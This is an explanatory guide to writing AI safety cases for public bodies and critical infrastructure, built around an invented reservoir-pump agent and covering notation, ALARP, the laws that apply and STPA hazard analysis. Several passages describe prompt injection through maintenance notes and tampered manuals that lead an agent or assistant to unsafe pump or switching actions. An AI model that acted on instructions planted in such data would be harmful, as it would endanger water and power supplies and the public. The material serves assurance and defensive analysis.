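# Constructing and assessing safety cases for AI in government and critical infrastructure

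## What a safety case is and why AI systems are hard to argue for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases to justify running something dangerous, and an independent assessor examines the reasoning. Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have been adapting the method to AI systems, including those that serve public bodies or help run water and power networks. The method was developed for machines whose designers knew in detail how they worked. Nobody understands a large AI model in that detail, which causes much of the difficulty in arguing that an AI system is safe.

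### Claim, argument and evidence

Every safety case has three components. The claim is the statement that the case is meant to establish. The evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, logs and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to decide when the pumps that fill a reservoir start and stop, so that it can buy electricity when the price is low. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or credentials as well as producing text.) A very small safety case for this imaginary agent might look like this:

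- Top claim: the agent is acceptably safe for scheduling the pumps at this reservoir.
  - Argument: the hazards are an overflow and an empty reservoir. The agent can cause them only by sending a bad schedule or by sending none, and each sub-claim deals with one of those.
    - Sub-claim 1: no schedule that would overflow or empty the reservoir reaches the pumps.
      - Evidence: records of trials in which engineers submitted bad schedules on purpose and the control software blocked them.
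    - Sub-claim 2: if the agent stops responding, the pumps go back to their old fixed timetable in time.
      - Evidence: records of drills in which staff disconnected the agent.

A hazard here is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Both sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false, because neither sub-claim covers pressure surges. Pumps that start and stop too often can send surges down a water main and burst it. More trials of the same sort would never reveal this gap, so someone has to read the argument and notice that its list of hazards is incomplete.

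Engineers usually draw these trees in one of two notations. Claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE, has one symbol for each part. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CAE claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects that statement to what the safety case's writers know or assume. Goal structuring notation, or GSN, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. It calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions", and it adds symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The pump example could be drawn in either notation with little change. In both, writers can still leave out the argument between a claim and its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published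 CAE template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

### From reactors to other industries

The safety case began in British nuclear regulation. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965. Under the 1965 Act, every nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. A standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002).

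Other industries mostly followed after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident happened at Seveso in Italy two years later. British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers who handled dangerous substances to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The railways followed in 1994, as privatisation was splitting one organisation into many, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases part of its procurement standard in 1996. Car makers, suppliers of health software and managers of high-rise buildings have since started using them.

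A change in how British regulators worked lay behind this spread. Under the older approach, the regulator prescribed technical rules and the company showed that it had obeyed them. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, describe a shift to goals, in which the regulator states what the company must achieve and the company has to demonstrate that it has done so by whatever means suit its plant. This leaves room for new technology, which is a large part of the appeal for AI. The company is still constrained, however. Wilkinson notes that once a British regulator accepted an installation's safety case, it became an offence to run the installation except as the case described.

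Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, yet aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases can become a box-ticking exercise. The inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft made this criticism forcefully. The evidence in favour of safety cases is mostly anecdotal. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator who, while preparing a safety case, realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Such accounts make it plausible that writing the argument down helps the people who write it, but they can't establish how many accidents it has prevented.

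### How safe is "acceptably safe"?

A safety case argues that risk is acceptably low, not that harm is impossible. In Britain the usual test is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, explains the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide written mainly for its new staff. The guide takes its definition from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The owner of the risk weighs it against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may decline a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

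ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second water-level sensor at the reservoir would cost £60,000 over its life and reduce the expected losses from overflows by £40,000. Under an ordinary analysis, the company would not fit the sensor, because it costs more than it saves. Under ALARP, the company has to fit it unless £60,000 is grossly disproportionate to £40,000, and a ratio of 1.5 to 1 probably is not. HSE gives no formula for the ratio, but says that the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion must be before a company may refuse a measure. In its deliberately extreme examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

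In practice, regulators divide risks into three regions, according to Sujan and colleagues. Some risks are so high that nobody may run the system, and others are so low that no further action is necessary. Society tolerates the risks in between only if reducing them further is impracticable or grossly disproportionate in cost.

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation, because the inspector compares what the company does with recognised good practice in its industry. For new technology with no relevant good practice, HSE's guide says the company should follow existing practice as far as it applies, consider what more it could do, and weigh each further measure from first principles. A water company with an AI agent is in roughly that position. It can use established practice for pumps, alarms and control software, but it will have to argue much more of the case for the agent itself from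 first principles.

### What other documents let a reader conclude

An organisation that adopts an AI system usually collects several other documents about it, and people easily mistake one of them for a safety case. Asking what a reader could conclude from each document helps to tell them apart.

A system card is a developer's published description of a model, with its test scores and known weaknesses. It shows what the developer measured and what it chose to disclose. A reader can't conclude from it that the model is safe to schedule the pumps at a particular reservoir, because the developer knows nothing about that reservoir.

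A test report supports a conclusion about the tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates the measured claim, which is what the testers did and saw, from the useful claim that somebody wants to draw from it. If engineers simulate 5,000 days of pumping, the measured claim is that they saw no overflow in the simulation. The useful claim is that the reservoir will not overflow in service, and supporting it requires a reason to think that the simulated days resemble real ones. Even with a perfect simulation and independent days, 5,000 days without an overflow show with 95% confidence only that the daily chance of one is below about 3 in 5,000, which would still allow an overflow every four or five years on average.

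A completed compliance checklist shows that the organisation took the listed steps, but not that those steps were enough. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, not only that its design follows a standard or that testers used the best techniques. Public bodies often write an impact assessment before they adopt a system, setting out who might suffer, how, and what the body intends to do about it. The assessment shows that officials foresaw certain harms, but not whether the planned measures work.

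All four can serve as evidence in a safety case. The safety case adds the reasoning for why they suffice for this system in this setting. Buhl and colleagues stress that its reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

### Three features of AI that strain the method

Traditional safety cases depend on what engineers know before the machine runs. Engineers design to a precise specification, trace systematically how each part could fail, and expect the same input to produce the same output. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. They accept that older safety cases already dealt with chance, human operators and gradual drift, but argue that modern AI brings difficulties of a different kind. Three of these matter most to an operator, the organisation that deploys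 the system and is responsible for it.

The first is that developers discover a model's abilities and weaknesses after training, through testing and use. They train it on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next word, instead of writing its abilities line by line. Lee and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as data. The water company might test its agent on thousands of schedules and learn only later that a sentence in a maintenance note can make the agent change a schedule. A hazard analysis at the design stage can't list a behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a claim that the agent cannot do something is only as good as the search for counterexamples.

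AI systems are also hard to argue for because some of their tasks have no settled right answer to test against. Whether a reservoir overflowed is a matter of fact, but two experienced officials may well score the same contract bid differently, and an AI system that agrees with one of them is not necessarily right. Many AI systems also take over work from people or older software that nobody ever formally certified, so safety case authors fall back on claiming that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is called the comparator. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the literature they reviewed frequently leave the comparator's own safety undefined. Such a claim gives weak assurance if nobody has measured how the comparator performs.

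The third difficulty is as much commercial as technical, because an operator of AI often depends on an outside supplier's model, which the supplier may update without notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification. After an update, the evidence describes a model that is no longer running. The company would have to repeat the 5,000 simulated days or find some reason to believe that the results still apply. Few studies have addressed this problem so far. At most a tenth of those in the review link their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about how to act on what the monitoring shows.

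Lee and colleagues conclude that safety cases for AI must rely more on observed behaviour and less on design. Specialists in traditional safety assurance are wary of moving far in that direction. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in the argument. They complain that safety cases for the most capable AI models tend to start at the point of release. Both positions have some force for an operator. It usually buys its model ready-made and had no say in the training, so it can observe little about the model except its behaviour, but it does decide what to build around the model.

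### The system is larger than the model

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, treat safety as a property of a whole system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. By the same reasoning, nobody can certify a language model as safe for pumping water in general. The system in the water company's case includes the level sensors, the link to the pumps, the control-room staff who can override a schedule, and the route by which the supplier delivers updates.

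The accident record in aviation supports drawing the boundary this widely. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failures behind modern aircraft accidents have been in safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, and no accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. A water company would repeat the mistake if it spent its whole budget on evaluating the model and never asked what happens when the reservoir's level gauge sticks.

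In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". They consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy from the inside, and would treat it as an untrusted component whose output is checked by something more dependable. For the pumps, finding a cheap schedule is hard, but checking that a schedule keeps the water between two levels is easy. Conventional software can do the check if the company has written down the two levels, which is one reason to fix the specification before choosing the model. The safety case then depends less on how the model reasons and more on a check that engineers can examine line by line.

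The advice is harder to follow when nobody can write down what counts as a correct output. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for much office work people recognise a good result only when they see it, and that the checker may also have to be an AI system. A department that uses AI to score bids has no equivalent of the two water levels. It can enforce some rules, such as keeping late bids out, but it will have to check the scores largely by comparing them with those of its own evaluators, whose error rate it may never have measured.

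## Who has to make the argument: legal duties of developers and operators

Whether anyone has to write a safety case for an AI system depends mostly on the industry that will use it. British nuclear operators, defence contractors and English hospitals must write safety cases for many of their systems, with or without AI in them. The newer rules about AI mostly require pieces of a safety case, such as a risk assessment, a test report or a monitoring plan, but they don't require anyone to combine these into an argument that the system is safe enough.

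A British water company is closer to the second situation. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires it to reduce risks to its staff and the public as far as reasonably practicable, but it can start its pumps without first writing a safety case. Writing one for the scheduling agent would be voluntary but sensible, because if the company were prosecuted under the Act, it would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

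### Regimes that require a safety case

In the nuclear industry, the company that holds the site licence must make the safety case. The case has to identify the limits within which the plant must operate, and the licence obliges the company to control any modification that could affect safety. The company has to sort proposed modifications by their importance, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its agreement before the most serious ones go ahead. These rules apply whether or not a modification involves AI. A licensee that wanted an AI system to adjust the cooling of a reactor would have to justify the change and probably wait for ONR's agreement. The company that trained the model has no duty under the licence, so the licensee can get evidence from it only by contract.

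British defence has two sets of rules that work together. Defence Standard 00-056, on safety management, binds a supplier once the Ministry of Defence writes it into a contract, and requires the supplier to produce a safety case for the system it delivers. The ministry's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), a policy on dependable AI, binds its own staff from the first research on a system to its disposal, and treats compliance as a responsibility shared with suppliers. The policy covers language models used in personnel work and software that recognises objects in surveillance images, but excludes common office tools where the risk is low.

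JSP 936 requires a hazard analysis, which must cover the ways training data could be faulty, but it does not itself require a safety case. The project team must report any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the AI enters the safety case at that point. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI differs from ordinary software in its low-level requirements and in how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", or protection built into the system around the AI.

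The ministry gives an AI project an ethical risk rating that determines who must approve it. Approval for projects rated minor or moderate stays within the part of the ministry that runs them. Major projects go to defence-wide bodies such as the investment committee, and severe and critical ones go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned controls are in place and work as intended. A dangerous system with impressive controls on paper can therefore get a low rating and a junior approver, even though the main thing to question about such a system is whether the controls work. Outsiders have trouble checking how officials arrive at the ratings because the ministry reserved its assessment framework for a second part of JSP 936, which was not publicly available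 when the ministry's research partners compiled AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a set of materials for defence AI teams.

The NHS in England divides the work of making a safety case between developer and operator. Under the clinical safety standard DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case report before release. Under DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the system does the same for its own setting before the system goes live. Both have to revise their reports when the system or its use changes in a way that affects safety. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who approves the report. No outside regulator has to approve either document, although software that counts as a medical device needs separate regulatory approval.

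### The operator's half: prostate cancer diagnosis

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hospital's half of the work. It covers software by Paige, an American company, that examines digital images of prostate biopsies. One module marks a slide as benign or suspicious and points to the spot most likely to contain cancer. A second module grades and measures any cancer the first one finds. Three NHS trusts were trying the software in a study called ARTICULATE PRO, but the safety case draws on only one of them because the technical set-up differed between sites.

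Although Paige already had regulatory approval, Jia and colleagues see a role for a hospital's own safety case. They argue that approval gives confidence in how a company developed its product, but that a regulator cannot foresee every way hospitals will use it. Paige's approvals covered different uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the detection module only as a second reader, which checks a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. The British and European marks also allowed pathologists to consult it while making the diagnosis, as they do in the safety case's workflow. An NHS hospital therefore can't rely on the FDA's conclusion and needs its own reason to believe that pathologists who see the AI's answer early will still catch its mistakes.

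Jia and colleagues built the case in four steps. First, they mapped the clinical workflow, from the clinician who takes the biopsy to the pathologist who can click an "AI button" on the review screen. Second, they looked for hazards, for which they recommend methods such as HAZOP, in which a team asks how each step of a process could deviate from what its designers intended. Third, they estimated how likely and severe each hazard's consequences were and looked for controls. For this step they recommend "bow tie" diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the controls in between, so that doctors and engineers can see where protection is weak. Finally, they assembled the results into a safety argument.

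The workflow map contains information that testing the software alone would not provide. For example, the software analyses only slides with one standard stain, and the grading module runs only after the detection module has found cancer. If the detection module misses a tumour, the pathologist gets no grade. The two modules' errors are therefore not independent, and a hospital that multiplied their separate error rates would underestimate how often both fail.

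The hospital validated the software itself and approved it through the governance processes of the department and the trust. The department has to keep monitoring it, with the aim of gaining accreditation under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. Two of the seven people who wrote the safety case worked for Paige, which helps to get the technical facts right but means that readers should not treat the paper as an independent assessment.

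*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a later trial report, gives some idea of the evidence behind the deployment. It covers 1,613 cases at the three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. The trusts introduced the software in phases, starting with a baseline phase in which pathologists worked without it. In the next two phases, pathologists completed and locked their own report before opening the AI's output, and recorded any disagreement to be resolved before the report became final. The researchers concluded that the deployment was safe. The evaluation's lead author was Clare Verrill, who also co-wrote the safety case (University of Oxford, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, 2026). The phased design gives good evidence about ordinary errors, but 1,049 cases are too few to provide much evidence about rare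 ones. Even if the AI had contributed to no serious harm in any of them, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about 1 in 350.

### Regimes that require parts of a safety case

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the developer intends it as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Many systems used in public services are also high-risk, including those that help authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage risks throughout the system's life and judge any remaining risk to be acceptable. It must also write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and give operators instructions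 for use.

For both infrastructure and benefits systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result. The operator, or "deployer", has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure from this duty. A water company could therefore comply as a deployer without writing down why its installation is safe.

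It is unclear whether the pump agent would be high-risk. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to fit an agent that could burst a water main. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, an agent that runs the pumps to save money might not be high-risk, while a less dangerous system that only monitors the pressure would be. A careful company would assume that the agent is high-risk, since its worst failures would be just as harmful under either classification.

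Under the Act, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as infrastructure and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Anyone planning a deployment should check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to them. A postponement gives the developer more time to produce its documentation but does not reduce the hazards at the reservoir in the meantime.

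In the United States, the main federal rules bind the government's own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that includes an independent review and an official's signed acceptance of the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep people able to intervene and let those affected appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use. Independent review and a signature are also common in safety case regimes. However, the signatory receives a set of findings about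 purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and the memorandum leaves it to the agency to explain why these findings make the risk acceptable. The rules would apply to the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, but not to a city's water utility.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does apply to infrastructure companies. It mostly restricts the government's power to regulate private computing, but one section covers AI systems that control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. After deploying such a system, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nobody has to approve the policy. A safety case would normally come before deployment, because it is supposed to inform the decision to switch the system on.

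### Advice from nine security agencies

The most detailed official guidance for a company like the one in the pump example is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which isn't law. Nine agencies from seven countries produced it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. The guidance sets out four principles.

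The first is to understand AI and how it can fail in a plant. A model may lose accuracy as the plant changes, false alarms may distract the control room, and staff who rely on the AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other sources, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. Language models can invent facts, so the agencies advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They note that companies typically use language models in their business networks, on data exported from the plant. To follow this advice with a pump agent that runs on a language model, the company needs something other than the model to decide whether a proposed schedule is safe.

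Under the second principle, the company asks whether it needs AI or whether an established technology would do. It should also protect its plant data, find out what AI its equipment suppliers have built into their products, and plan how the new system will connect to the old one. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. They advise companies to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure every process can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

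To illustrate the business case, the agencies describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The company aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in overall effectiveness. Its safety requirements are much vaguer, and erroneous alarms only have to be "rare". The only risk the agencies list is that the company might replace equipment too early. A safety case would start with a hazard they don't mention, which is that the AI could miss a failure and the generator could break down while everyone believes it is healthy.

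The third principle covers governance and assurance. Senior leaders, plant engineers, AI specialists and the cybersecurity team should have defined roles, as should the supplier where oversight depends on it. Operators should fit the AI into their existing security framework, test it thoroughly and check which regulations apply. The fourth principle covers the system once it is running. Operators should monitor it, build in ways for it to fail safely, and include it in their incident response plans.

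A company that followed all four principles would have most of the evidence for a safety case. It would still have to set the level of risk it accepts and argue that its measures reach that level, and the agencies offer little help with either. As security agencies, they give better guidance on what could go wrong than on how to decide when a company has done enough.

### Dividing the argument when the model is bought

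Most operators will buy their model or rent access to it. A practical way to divide the argument is for the developer to state guarantees and the conditions under which they hold. The operator then shows that its use meets those conditions and argues that the whole system is safe.

The developer shows that a guarantee, G, holds if a set of conditions, A, is met. The operator must show that A is met in its own setting and that G, combined with its own safeguards, is enough to establish the top claim. If A is not met there, G may not hold, however carefully the developer tested it.

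The defence rules already work along these lines. The Ministry of Defence requires every model built for real-world use to come with information about its assumptions, dependencies and known weaknesses. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, the project team must identify the "military delta", meaning the differences between the conditions for which the maker designed the product and those in which the forces will use it. It then has to test how far performance drops. A water company could do the same exercise for a model designed for offices. With invented figures, its part of the argument might look like this:

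| The developer's guarantee | Conditions on which it holds | What the water company must show |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 answer in 1,000 contains a serious numerical error | The questions resemble the test questions, and a person reads each answer before acting | Pumping problems resemble the test questions, and something checks every schedule before it reaches the pumps |
| The model resists 99% of attempts to plant instructions in a document | The attempts resemble those in the test | Who can write text that the agent reads, and what damage a successful attempt could do |
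| The test results describe version 4 of the model | The supplier changes neither the model nor its settings | The contract fixes the version, or the company repeats the tests after a change |

The second condition in the first row is easy to miss. Suppose the developer tested its model as a chat product and published the error rate of 1 in 1,000. In a chat, an engineer reads each answer and might notice that a schedule would empty the reservoir. The water company then connects the same model to a tool that sends a new schedule straight to the pumps every half hour. At 48 schedules a day and the published error rate, a seriously wrong one reaches the pumps about every three weeks. The developer's figure is still correct, but no engineer now reads the schedules before they reach the pumps, and neither company has tested the model with the tool.

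Connecting the model to tools also changes what it reads. The chat product mostly received questions from its user, whereas the agent reads sensor data, maintenance notes and perhaps emails, some of which an outsider could have written. A developer that tested only for harmful requests from users has no evidence about how the model handles these other inputs, and the operator may wrongly assume that the testing covered them. The company can fill the gap by restoring the missing condition, for instance with a checker between the agent and the pumps, or by collecting new evidence on the assembled system.

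The law may put the whole burden on the company that adapts an AI system for a high-risk use. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A water company that turned a general-purpose chat model into a safety component could therefore be responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of a system whose core it did not help build. The original developer would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

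Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) similarly holds that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors or language models, according to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of an FCA report.

### What a buyer can demand

Finance also has some of the best figures on how much operators depend on bought-in AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the Bank's fourth survey of the subject with the FCA. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those most important to the business, and both shares had risen considerably since 2024. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with model providers. Many firms described their cloud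 suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded, that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 that completed the full survey, and that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector. The survey figures measure dependence on suppliers, not how often firms accept suppliers' assurances without checking them. Water companies and government departments may depend on suppliers more or less than banks do.

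Dependence on a supplier limits what an operator can find out for its safety case. At a meeting of industry members with the Bank and the FCA, participants discussed how little firms may see of a model's design and how little control they may have over updates, which often arrive at short notice (AI Consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An operator has the most power to change this before it signs the contract. Afterwards, it may need evidence that the supplier has no obligation to provide.

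CISA and its partner agencies list terms an infrastructure company should seek from a supplier. The supplier should disclose what AI its product contains and where the model runs, and should warn the buyer if it discovers signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The buyer should be able to disable AI features, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. The survey of financial firms found that similar matters are getting more attention in contract negotiations, including audit rights, transparency about a model's limitations, control over updates, and liability.

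Each of these terms can support a particular step in the safety case. For example, the warning duty requires the supplier to tell the operator when a guarantee has failed, and a right of audit lets an assessor see the tests behind that guarantee. A liability clause provides less support than it may seem to, because making the supplier pay for a flooded street gives it a reason to be careful but is not evidence that the street won't flood.

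A single water company may have little success demanding any of this from a supplier with millions of customers, but buyers could do better together. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a trade body's account of a British government plan, describes a proposed voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would examine AI suppliers against agreed standards. Financial regulators could accept the resulting certificate as evidence of basic due diligence, so that each bank would not have to repeat the same investigation. Infrastructure companies could use a similar scheme. The certificate would support the developer's guarantees, but every operator would still have to show that the conditions hold at its own site.

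If the supplier refuses to give a usable guarantee, the operator can follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to treat the model as untrusted, and base the safety argument on safeguards that the operator controls and can test. An operator with no such safeguard for the task has good reason not to buy the model.

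## Stating the claim: system boundary, hazards and the level of risk accepted

An operator that decides to go ahead with an AI system has to write down the claim it will argue. "The agent is safe" is too vague to check. To make the claim precise, the operator defines the system's boundary, states its use and setting, identifies the hazards, and sets the acceptance criterion, which is the highest level of risk at which the system counts as acceptably safe.

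The criterion has to be in writing before testing starts. Suppose an agent sends three dangerous commands in a trial of 10,000. If the company had already set a limit of one in 10,000, it would know that the trial had gone badly. Otherwise, it might set the limit at five in 10,000 after seeing the result, and an assessor who read only the finished safety case could not tell that it had done so.

The water company's pump-scheduling agent will illustrate all four steps. The example is constructed and its figures are invented, but its details stay the same from here on. Once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, the agent issues a command that sets which pumps run until the next command. The station keeps its hard-wired trips, which are switches connected directly to the pumps. They stop a pump in dangerous conditions regardless of any computer's commands.

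### Drawing the boundary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, recommends drawing the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind that might carry the material towards a city. For the water company, the system includes the model, the tools through which it sends commands, the data it reads, the control-room staff, and the fixed timetable that takes over if the agent stops. Rainfall, customers' demand and the price of electricity are outside the boundary because the company can't control them, although it still has to plan for them.

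The supplier's updates also belong inside the system boundary, although the company controls them only through its contract. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world, as the kind of failure that an analysis of the algorithm alone would miss.

The documents that an AI system reads are also easy to leave out of the system boundary. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical electricity operator whose AI assistant consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired human operator under time pressure accepts it. A safety case that drew the boundary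 around the model alone would show nothing wrong, because the model worked normally on the information it had.

A wide boundary also includes whoever can stop the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company and drew the boundary around the whole company. In public documents, they found an authority to pause or restrict the agent but no named person or body holding it. They also found a named controller who could widen the agent's use early, but no counterpart who could narrow it. These are gaps in what companies publish, and the companies may well have filled them internally. The water company can check its own arrangements more easily, by writing on its diagram who may switch the agent off outside working hours.

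### Stating the use and the setting

The use is what the operator wants the system to do, and the setting is the conditions in which it will do it. Operators often describe the setting from their written procedures, which may differ from what staff actually do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. The procedure says that a nurse should have a written prescription before giving an intravenous drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug and write the prescription later. An AI system that required the prescription first would follow the procedure and delay the treatment. The water company should likewise find out how often its staff depart from the old pumping timetable, and why, before it describes the agent's job as replacing that timetable.

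Habli and colleagues at the University of York also want a safety case to argue separately that the system stays safe inside its intended setting and that it stays safe when conditions move outside it. The water company might intend the agent only for normal demand, but a large fire or a burst main could push demand far above anything in the agent's trials. The company needs to say how it would recognise this and what would take over from the agent.

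### Finding hazards through control actions

The handbook's method is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. An analyst using it begins with losses, meaning any outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as injury, flooded homes or a day without water. The analyst then lists the hazards that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions outside the system. The water company's agent has three:

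- pressure in the mains falls too low to supply customers;
- the reservoir overflows;
- frequent pump starts send pressure surges down the main.

"The level sensor fails" is a cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who starts from component failures tends to overlook less obvious causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the list should define what unsafe means. If there are more than about seven to ten hazards, they suggest grouping them.

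Next the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then asks how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. STPA calls a command that could do so an unsafe control action and recognises four kinds. For the pump agent, the four kinds might produce the following entries.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
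|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The agent starts both pumps because electricity is cheap, although the reservoir is nearly full | Overflow |
| Not given | The agent sends no command to start the pumps before the morning peak | Low pressure |
| Given too early or too late | The agent waits for a lower price and starts the pumps after demand has already risen | Low pressure |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | The agent stops the pumps when the price rises, before the reservoir holds enough for the day | Low pressure |

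The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time, such as running a pump. Each entry should name the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. Starting both pumps at three in the morning is dangerous when the reservoir is nearly full and sensible when it is half empty, so the context has to specify when the command is dangerous. The table also lacks an entry for surges. The analyst has to look at several commands in a row to find one, because a single start can't be too frequent on its own.

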